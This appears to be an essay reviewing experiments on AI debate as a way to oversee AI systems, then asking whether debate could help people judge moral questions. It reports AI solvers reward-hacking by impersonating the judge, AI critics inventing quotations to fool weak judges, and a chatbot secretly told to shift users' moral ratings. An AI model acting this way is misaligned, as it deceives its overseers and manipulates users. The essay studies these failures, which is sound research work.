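Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technical developments, including quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Of the 80 in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. The consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate than before.

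The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, though, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started close to 50%. People who start below 50% can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. After the debate, 53 of the 92 people in the debate group were right. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from half, in either direction, about one time in six.

Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate but not after consultancy. They don't report a test comparing the two directly for human judges. In a rough test using their counts, chance could explain the difference between the groups' final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference in how much the groups' scores changed, but that comparison depends on the debate group's low starting score.

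Another 232 participants in the same experiment read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Adding them to the first 92 gives a steadier estimate. Of all 324 people, 48% were right before the debate and 59% afterwards. The gain is about ten points instead of sixteen, but in a group this large, 59% is clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have helped people with these questions, though by less than the headline result suggests.

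#### Discussing the debate afterwards

The 232 additional participants then talked the debate over, as the argumentative theory recommends. In one condition, 127 people discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other condition, 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

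This result is disappointing for the theory, but the conditions were unfavorable. Group members were not experts and had all read about the same claim, so they had few different facts to share. Nobody could prove the answer to the others, the way a student can in the four-card problem. The groups could still have gained by examining the arguments more closely, but apparently did not.

Judges were more accurate when they voted than when they talked. When Carro and colleagues sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time. We would expect about this result from arithmetic alone, because if three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time.

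People also didn't clearly learn anything they could apply to other questions. Another 89 participants read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. By contrast, many people who discussed the puzzle about Linda's marriage could then solve new puzzles with the same structure.

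### When AI judges benefit

Researchers also want AI systems to act as judges, since people are too slow and expensive to judge every debate used in training. The results are mixed. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90% and may have lowered another's from 85% to 79%. These models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

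Small models did worst as judges. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% before the debates to 48% afterwards, largely because it favoured whichever argument it read first. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% of the time when that argument came second.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates debate's successes from its failures. A strong model (the proposer) wrote a solution to a programming or pattern puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with the proposer alone, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the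 improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. On the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and having a critic seemed to make the judge less careful. Without a critic, one of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in 16% to 31% and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said.

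In Mercier and Sperber's terms, this judge stopped checking the content of the message and relied on its source. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and also applies to people. A judge who hears two fluent advisers may be tempted to side with the one who sounds more expert.

Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made almost no difference. In at least 94% of cases, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Mercier expects the back-and-forth to matter among people, who tend to start with weak reasons. An AI critic that has already examined the solution may give its best objection at once. If so, much of the benefit of debate comes from having an independent critic.

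### Training AI systems by debate

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, AI systems would train by debating and then answer questions without debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested such training on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one AI system, the judge, rates the answers of another, which learns to produce answers that get high ratings. The system being trained may learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

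When the solver had no opponent, its solutions quickly began to include comments that impersonated the judge, and nearly all of them contained such comments well before the end of training. The judge's evaluations became shorter and more superficial. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its ratings kept rising.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward the less the judge believed the solution. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained close to that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, but no key would exist for the questions where debate is most needed. Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, but avoiding the later decline may matter more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

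The critic did not become honest. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it for defeating those solutions, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, whereas rebuttals were not useful in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

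Critics also won almost every debate when they could write as much as they liked, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critics to 150 words. They think that debate training will normally teach the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Another team, whose work they discuss, found that debate training on easier problems made the solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

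These results complicate the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A critic can also lie, by claiming to have found a mistake where there is none, which the honest solver then has to refute. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite accurately, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

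### Persuasion and accuracy

Debate rewards persuasion, so it matters whether more persuasive AI systems lead people towards the truth. Khan and colleagues found that optimising debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people took part in their experiments, in which 19 language models tried to change opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive, mainly further training and instructions to supply plenty of information, also tended to make their claims less accurate.

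Khan and colleagues counted how many of the judges' answers were right, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted how many of the AI systems' statements were true. A debate can contain more falsehoods and still lead more judges to the right answer if the opposing debater exposes enough of them.

The models in the political conversations had no such opponent. If one of them gave ten statistics in favour of a policy, three of them wrong, the person would have had to notice the errors herself. Khan's debaters faced a rival with access to the same story and could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Greater skill probably helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, because the story contained better evidence for the right answer.

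Later work supports this explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when models were trained by debating copies of themselves. In his talk, Michael says debate was the only procedure they tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The advantage therefore seems to come from having an opponent, and greater persuasiveness without one may well do harm.

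A debater can expose a false claim only if it recognises that the claim is false. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues mathematically that when two models have learned from identical data, debate between them reduces to something like feedback from a single model. In both recent experiments with human judges, the debaters were copies of one model. They were assigned opposite sides of the question, but they may have shared a mistaken belief about a supporting fact, which neither would have had reason to challenge.

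A judge can also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters may select and interpret evidence in ways that influence the judge's later decisions, without stating anything false. For example, a judge might correctly conclude that cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones but wrongly infer that cloth masks are useless. This debate would count as a success in an experiment that scores only the verdict.

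### Watching an argument and taking part in one

AI debate helps human judges much less than group discussion helps people solve the four-card problem, the best-known logic problem. In both recent experiments, reading a debate reduced wrong answers by about a fifth. In Moshman and Geil's study, the error rate on the four-card problem was about three-quarters lower in groups than among people working alone. Much of this difference is probably due to the questions, since nobody can prove a fact about supersonic aircraft in three short speeches. But the judge of an AI debate is also in a different position from a member of a group.

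The judge mostly watches the debate. The woman who warned her neighbour about the footbridge could start from things she knew he believed, but Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judge believed, and the judge could not question them. If a judge had misunderstood the subject in her own way, as people do when they subtract an imaginary loss from the horse trader's profit, the debaters might not have addressed her mistake.

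Letting the judge ask questions might help. The judges of COVID-19 claims could ask them, but the experiment had no comparison group that only read the debates, so it did not test whether asking helped. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues saw no clear benefit when AI judges asked questions, although a confused person may need to ask more than an AI judge does.

Judges who only watch a debate should also have an advantage, since Mercier and Sperber think people judge arguments best when they have nothing to defend. Both experiments reduced this advantage by asking judges to commit to an answer first. Judges of COVID-19 claims who began with little confidence answered correctly 76.7% of the time after a debate and 56.4% of the time after a consultancy. The difference between the two procedures was smaller for judges who began more confident. Carro and colleagues likewise found larger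 gains among less confident judges, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

When debaters are assigned their sides, the judge also learns nothing from their continued disagreement, whereas students in a group can treat a member's change of mind as evidence. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the critic agree with the proposer. The judge could then treat agreement as evidence, although a critic trying to mislead her could also agree with a wrong answer.

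Finally, the debaters may be much better at arguing than the judge, unlike students in a group. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a fluent case for either side, and people still improved after hearing them argue. But the researchers had only instructed these models to argue their side, not trained them against human judges. Kenton and colleagues did train their critic to win, and it learned to invent quotations when the judge was too weak to catch them.

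## Experiments with AI argument on moral questions

In a debate about a solution to a mathematics problem, researchers can check an AI critic's quotations against the solution to see whether the critic invented them, and they can check the solution against an answer key. Moral questions, such as whether a daughter should move her father into a care home, have no answer key, so researchers can't calculate how often judges answer them correctly.

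One way to score AI answers to moral questions is to treat the opinion of most people, or of experts, as the answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of how well language models handle moral questions, and 52 compared the models' verdicts with some kind of reference. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and that majority opinions can even contradict each other.

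Suppose the daughter, her brother and their aunt discuss whether to move the father against his will. The brother opposes the move because he thinks their father still understands his situation and that anyone who does should have the final say. The daughter agrees that their father understands but thinks he shouldn't have the final say. The aunt thinks people who understand their situation should decide for themselves, but that the father no longer understands his. A majority believes that he understands, and a majority believes that people who understand should decide, yet a majority also favours moving him. No consistent adviser could agree with the majority on all three points.

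Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within the range reasonable people could accept, whether it gives adequate reasons, and whether it treats similar cases alike. Only 10 of the 69 evaluations tested the first of these, and 28 tested consistency. Experiments on AI argument mostly measure something simpler, such as who won the debate, how far opinions moved, or whether everyone agreed in the end.

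### Debaters that argue for their own view

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran the most thorough test of AI debate on questions of this kind. They pointed out that a debater that believes a false answer can defend it without lying. Researchers can find out which side a model takes when nobody has assigned it one, and then test whether it argues better for that side, without knowing which side is right.

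Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each question several times and in different words to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The models then debated one another, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

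Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, then chose its side. For example, a model that put duty before retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often than when they read nothing about the judge. The description was only for the debaters, since the real judge had instructions to be objective.

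An AI adviser that knew the daughter was leaning towards the care home might therefore argue for it to her and against it to her brother. Assigning the sides in a debate prevents this, whether or not the question has a right answer.

The debaters won more often when they argued for the view they had held beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but there is a simpler explanation. In debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, which the researchers put down largely to the judge's own prior views. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has. If the judge and all the debaters think he shouldn't, and the judge picks that side in 85% of debates regardless, the debaters will win 85% of the time when they argue for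 their own view and 15% when they argue against it. Their sincerity need not have contributed anything. (It is also hard to call this a question without an agreed answer.)

Even if sincerity does help, a debater can sincerely defend a false belief, such as a prejudice it picked up in training. The experiment therefore supports, at most, the claim that a debater has an advantage when it believes what it argues. For the truth to have the advantage on moral questions, the models' moral beliefs would also have to be mostly right, which the experiment couldn't test.

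The debaters' skill also affected who won. Excluding ties, o3 beat Gemini in 80% of the debates where both wrote at the same time, even though each model argued both sides of every question. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing. Because of this advantage, Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time in their 2026 experiment.

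Another model, GPT-5, compared the arguments each debater had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters won less often when arguing that side. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more elaboration, as lying does for people, though they doubt how far the comparison with people holds. The side a model rejects may also be harder to defend and so need more evidence. An argument's rating alone was a poor guide to whether it would persuade, and neither the ratings nor the wins could show which side was right.

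These experiments involved only AI systems. Carro and colleagues list the lack of human judges as their first limitation, because a judge's own views matter so much on moral questions.

### One adviser, with and without reasons

The evidence is better on how people respond to moral advice from a single AI system. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from an adviser. Sonja defers to Rahij if she takes his word that it is raining, but if he points at the window, she looks and sees the rain herself. They argue that moral advice improves people only when it works in the second way, because someone who merely defers understands no more than before and still depends on the adviser.

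Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas to test which of the two happens. In one, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then discover that you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read short pieces of advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but the advice attributed to the philosopher was not clearly more persuasive.

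In the second study, 490 people first answered a dilemma themselves and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible advice on other problems and the rest useless advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold interpretive dance sessions. AdviceAI then advised everyone on the original dilemma, using the texts from the first study. In Landes and colleagues' statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the chatbot's earlier advice had been sensible or useless.

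The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice. In every group, AdviceAI was sensible beforehand and then recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons, for instance that the extra $100 could pay for something useful. Another read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The last group read the argument that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

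| What followed the recommendation | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points more altruistic |

The figure for good reasons follows from the combined average that Landes and colleagues report for the first two groups. The difference between those groups could be due to chance. The type of justification explained about 10% of the variation in how far people moved (a partial eta squared of 0.10), mainly because of the absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, so they advise caution about that result. They conclude that people adopt an AI system's moral recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They also cite a 2026 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's advice on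 whether to sacrifice someone was equally persuasive with and without a justification.

This result fits poorly with the argumentative theory. Mercier and Sperber expect listeners to check both who is speaking and what they say. These listeners gave no extra weight to a competent source in their moral judgments, and little or none to a good reason, even though they rated good reasons far better than no reason.

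The theory can be partly defended, because the good reasons gave people little new information. The "no reasons" text also repeated that the laptop would fetch $300 online instead of $200, so both groups could see the main selfish reason for selling it there. The study could also have missed a modest benefit from good reasons, because it was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about nine points, but not one of three. And people did reject nonsense, which is an undemanding form of vigilance. A better test would use a reason that most people hadn't thought of, such as a fact about dementia that changes what the father's refusal means.

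Debate differs from this kind of advice because the judge hears two recommendations. Suppose a bare recommendation moves the daughter seven points and good reasons add three. A single adviser with good reasons would move her ten points towards the care home, mostly through deference. If a second adviser argued equally well for keeping her father at home, she would end up where she started. If the second adviser gave only a bare recommendation, the two recommendations would cancel out, and the first adviser's reasons would move her three points towards the care home. People probably don't add up advice this neatly, but the example shows how an opponent might cancel out the effect of deference, and that the effect of reasons alone could be small.

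When a chatbot has no opponent, whoever writes its instructions can decide which way its advice will push people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives the instructions for a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach. People had rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9. The chatbot was told to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without telling people it was doing so. It might therefore persuade one person that an act was worse than she had thought, and another that the same act was less bad. According to the paper's title, the changes lasted, but that is not evidence that people's judgment improved.

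### Arguing against an AI system

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which people debated a political issue with an AI partner. Participants who defended their own view against the AI softened their position and thought better of people on the other side. Those who had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it changed less. The researchers suggest that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot eloquently support what they really believed discouraged these participants from reconsidering.

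This fits the argumentative theory, which predicts that people benefit when someone responds to their reasons. In earlier classroom debates between people, students who defended their own side tended to become more entrenched in it. Perhaps people mind losing a point to a chatbot less than losing one to a classmate. The strongest result is the difference between the two kinds of AI conversation. Comparisons with participants who had no AI partner were weaker, because the groups were small and their tasks differed slightly. Softer opinions are also not necessarily better.

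### An AI mediator

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could help people find common ground. In their study of 5,734 participants, published in *Science* in 2024, people in small groups wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. A language model drafted statements that might express common ground, the members criticised a draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found the same in a later virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

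The mediator chose among its drafts by predicting which ones the members would endorse. People can endorse a statement because they all have good reason to accept its position, or because it is vague. The daughter and her brother could both sign a statement that their father's safety and his wishes matter, and still not know what to do. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements took account of the minority's criticisms, so the mediator wasn't just restating the majority view. But it doesn't argue for either side, so its success is little evidence of whether people judge moral arguments well.

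### Panels of language models

Some researchers have language models discuss moral dilemmas with one another, without human participants. Earlier experiments had shown that groups of people became more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment with language models in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They tested six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds. The models rated how acceptable it was to harm someone in order to benefit more people.

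All six models rated harming one person to save others as more acceptable after discussion when the harm was direct and personal, such as pushing someone to his death to save five others. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch. Each group consisted of copies of the same model, so its members had no different knowledge to share, but their ratings still changed after discussion. The cause also seems to differ from the one in human groups. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which groups of people became more sensitive to consequences, whereas the AI groups, depending on the model, gave less weight to moral rules or more weight to strangers. An AI panel can therefore reach the same verdict as a human group without showing how the human group would reach it.

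The format of the discussion also matters. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed who was to blame for up to four rounds. In one format the models answered at the same time, and in the other they answered in turn and saw what earlier speakers had said.

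When pairs of models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. To separate the influences on each verdict, Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave every possible verdict a score, which in simplified form is

score = the model's general preference + the pull of the case + inertia + conformity × number of matching verdicts

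Inertia counts only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. The last term counts how many times other models have already given that verdict, and a higher score makes a verdict more likely. GPT-4.1 had strong inertia when all the models answered at once. When they took turns instead, it was one of the two that conformed most, and its verdict depended heavily on which models had answered before it. A user who saw only the final agreement would not know whether GPT-4.1 had kept its own verdict or conformed to the others.

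Models that came to agree on a verdict also cited more of the same values than before. They may have understood each other's reasons, or they may have been repeating them.

A panel's membership can affect its reasoning too. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system in which AI personas with different moral outlooks debate a medical dilemma and then vote in secret. The test case was a pandemic with too few ventilators. Zohny ran one panel with a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and another with a Kantian and a legal specialist in their place. The other four members stayed the same.

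Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chance of survival and broke ties with a weighted lottery, but the majorities were different. Three of the four continuing members voted differently on the second panel, according to the vote tables in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's own account of the project. (The paper's abstract says that all four changed their final positions.) The intensive-care nurse had wanted to let doctors move a ventilator from one patient to another with better prospects, but gave this up after the legal specialist explained the risks. The virtue ethicist left the majority for a policy that ruled out such withdrawals.

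Each panel debated only once, so some votes might have changed in a second debate even with the same six personas. The personas also cited studies that don't exist. Zohny presents ADEPT as a laboratory for mapping disagreements, not as a source of correct answers, and mapping disagreements is the more defensible use. If the daughter ran several panels with different members, she could find out which considerations kept coming up and which depended on who was present. She would learn much less from the number of votes for the care home, because whoever chooses the personas largely decides what the panel will consider.

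### People judging AI debates on moral questions

No published experiment seems to have had people judge debates between AI systems on moral questions and tested whether debate improves their judgment. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people in 2026, but they went back to using scientific and technical claims with known answers.

A few studies come close. In *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), 20 people rated how far they agreed with statements on eight topics, read debates that GPT-4 had held with itself, then rated the statements again. Debates in which one side was obviously biased had less effect on readers, which resembles the response to absurd reasons in the laptop study. But the experiment had only 20 readers and measured only agreement. In *Argumentative Experience* (2024), Shi, Liu and colleagues had several AI personas debate controversial issues to try to reduce readers' myside bias.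 This aim is closer to moral reflection, though someone can give both sides a fair hearing and still reach a poor conclusion.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without knowing the correct moral answers. They could use the laptop study's method and vary whether each debater gives good reasons, a bare assertion or nonsense. They could compare debate with a single adviser, and include a group that hears no arguments, since many people change their moral ratings within a week anyway. They could also ask about a similar case later to see whether the judges apply the same reasons.

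Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all evaluations of language models use scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. The daughter, however, has to work out which facts about her father matter, and an opposing adviser might help her most by raising one she had overlooked. An experiment could test this by leaving such a fact out of the case description and giving it to only one debater. If the judges changed their views no more when that debater raised the fact than when it only stated its conclusion, they would probably be deferring to it, and a second adviser would only give them someone else to defer to.

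## Whether the results extend to moral questions

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the case for AI debate on moral questions rests on results from other subjects. People are fairly good at recognising sound arguments about card puzzles and arithmetic, and AI debate seems to help them modestly with factual questions. How much of this carries over depends on how people judge moral arguments and what they can check them against.

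### Reasons to expect the results to carry over

In Mercier and Sperber's account, people use the same ability on every subject to sense how well a reason supports a conclusion. Suppose someone hears that fish farming causes pain, that it is wrong to cause pain for a trivial benefit, and that the taste of fish is a trivial benefit. She can see that she must either reject one of these claims or accept that farming fish for their taste is wrong. To see this, she needs only the ability she would use on the four-card problem, not moral expertise.

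People can also judge a philosophical argument without agreeing on its conclusion. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out that few of the big disputes in philosophy have ended, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, politics and other subjects, and rated each from 0 to 1.

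One of the texts is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0.05 or less, since that premise is only about what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral content, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this one at least 0.95. They didn't need a view on whether Bertie ought to marry Madeline to score either critique.

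Logical slips are probably the easiest flaws to agree on, though, and Cooper was the only rater for at least 430 of the critiques, so the collection is weaker evidence of agreement than its size suggests.

Another argument for extending the results to moral questions concerns what makes a moral answer right. Many philosophers aim for what John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles fit her judgments about cases. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* describes three steps towards it. A person consults her intuitions about some cases, formulates a principle that accounts for them, and tests the principle on similar cases, revising the principle or her judgments when they conflict. For example, she might feel that it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun, conclude that causing pain requires a serious reason, and then notice that this principle also applies to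 the animals she eats.

If the right answer to a moral question is whatever a person would accept at the end of deliberation, good arguments both help her find that answer and are part of what makes it right. The essay favours AI debate partly because two AI systems arguing resemble this kind of deliberation.

But even on this view, an argument that persuades her because she is tired or flattered doesn't make its conclusion right. Reflective equilibrium gives debate a goal, but doesn't show that debate reaches it. Peter Singer also objected in 1974 that people who start from different moral judgments could end up with different theories, each valid for the person who holds it.

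### When the last step is an intuition

The imaginary debate about prime numbers ended with a step the judge could verify, that 15 is 3 × 5. If she had made a mistake, anyone could have shown it to her. A debate about fish might end with the claim that a salmon's distress matters less than a family's supper, which the judge can assess only by asking herself whether it seems true. Mercier and Sperber would say that logic rests on intuition too, but nearly everyone comes to share the relevant intuitions about the four-card problem once somebody explains it, and turning the cards over would expose a mistaken one.

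In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses several other subjects that are hard to check, though less so than ethics. For example, nobody can grade a long-range forecast today, but researchers can grade short-range ones and learn which methods work. Carlsmith writes that people never get this kind of feedback in ethics. They can find out that opinions have converged, but convergence does not by itself show that the opinions are right.

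Competition between the debaters may make this worse. If the outcome depends on the judge's intuitions, a debater rewarded for winning has reason to learn which ones are easiest to change. It might call fish cold and slimy, while its opponent describes a trout gasping for breath. Neither description is false, so neither debater can refute the other's as it could refute an invented statistic. The opponent can point out that sliminess is irrelevant, but even if the judge agrees and recognizes that disgust influenced her, she may not know what she would have thought without it.

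### Is it wrong to eat farmed fish?

This question includes at least three others, which differ in how well they meet Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions for a demonstrable answer. The table has a row for each condition.

| | Do fish feel pain? | Are one's attitudes to fish and dogs consistent? | How much does animal pain weigh against human interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Partly | Yes | No |
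| Enough information | Not yet | Yes, once the judge states her beliefs | No, facts alone do not settle it |
| Judge can recognise the answer | Mostly by trusting experts | Yes, if there is a contradiction | No |
| Debater can demonstrate it | In part | Yes, if it can question her | It can refute some answers |

Whether fish feel pain is mainly a scientific question. Researchers can check whether fish have nerves that respond to injury, and whether an injured fish behaves more normally after a painkiller. Published studies have found evidence of both in some species. Sceptics reply that a fish might do all this without feeling anything, because it lacks the neocortex, the part of the brain on which many scientists think human pain depends. The two sides don't fully agree on what would count as evidence of a feeling, so more experiments might not settle the matter. A judge who isn't a biologist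 also has to take the findings on trust. The parts that experts have settled resemble the claims about COVID-19, and we might expect debate to help about as much with them. Debate could at most give her a reasonable estimate of the odds on the rest.

Consistency is much easier to demonstrate. Suppose the judge believes all of the following:

1. It is wrong to cause a dog serious pain for the sake of a nicer meal.
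2. Farming causes fish serious pain.
3. If it is wrong to treat one animal in some way, it is wrong to cause another animal the same pain for the same reason.
4. It is fine to farm fish for the sake of a nicer meal.

The first three beliefs contradict the fourth, and she can verify this for herself. A debater has to know what she believes before it can show her the contradiction, so it must be able to ask her. She can't work out from the contradiction alone which belief to give up. She could stop eating fish, or she could decide that dogs are special because people have bred them as companions and owe them loyalty. Whether that justifies treating dogs differently is another moral question, which she can't answer by logic alone.

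The question of how much animal pain weighs against human interests fails most of the conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that eating a fish is wrong if the expected harm to the fish is greater than the benefit to the diner. Let *p* be the probability that fish feel pain, *s* the hours of distress behind one meal, and *w* the weight of an hour of a fish's distress compared with an hour of the diner's. Let *b* be the number of hours of distress of her own that she would accept rather than give up the meal. Then eating the fish is wrong if

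*p* × *w* × *s* > *b*

Suppose *s* is 10 hours, *b* is half an hour, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that fish feel pain. The meal is then wrong if *w* is greater than 1/6. If a debate about the science raises her estimate to 60%, the meal is wrong if *w* is greater than 1/12. So the debate changes the verdict only for people whose *w* is between 1/12 and 1/6. Someone who gives a fish's distress half the weight of her own should already have refused the meal, and someone who gives it a hundredth of the weight will still eat it. A person who thinks animals have a right not to be farmed would reject the whole calculation.

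Argument can still narrow the range of plausible values for *w*. If the judge says that *w* is zero, a debater can ask whether it would be all right to torture fish for amusement, and most people would say no. But showing that zero is too low does not establish whether the right figure is a hundredth or a half. The groups looking for a rule behind a series of playing cards had the same difficulty.

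### Testing judges where the answers are known

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose AI debate, and Amanda Askell note that debate would be most useful on questions with no other source of truth, but that nobody could measure whether it had worked on those questions. They therefore suggest starting with questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't.

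The AI systems of 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, so the plan was for people to play the debaters. Two experts, one of them lying, might debate a question in their field before a judge who knows little about it. Researchers would try different rules and judges until they found a combination in which honesty was the best way to win. They would then replace the experts with AI systems and, eventually, trust the same kind of judge on questions without known answers.

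Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", following research on forecasting, where some amateurs were consistently better than their peers and brief training improved most people. Researchers have since carried out much of the early part of the plan, using AI debaters and questions about facts. They have not shown that a judge who does well on factual questions can be trusted on moral ones.

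#### Strong and weak judges

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies whatever qualities the judge brings to it. A judge who is biased but willing to correct herself benefits from a debater that points out the bias, but a judge who likes to hear her prejudices confirmed gives the debaters a reason to confirm them and may end up more biased than she began. If so, debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and add that the threshold might vary greatly between questions.

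Condorcet's jury theorem gives a similar result for voting. If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. So if only 40% of a town's people saw that the slave trade was wrong, a jury of 11 drawn at random from the town would usually have approved of it.

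A person could be above the threshold on questions about surgical masks but below it on questions about fish, if everyone she grew up with thought of fish as things. Testing her on masks would not reveal this.

#### Does skill at judging transfer?

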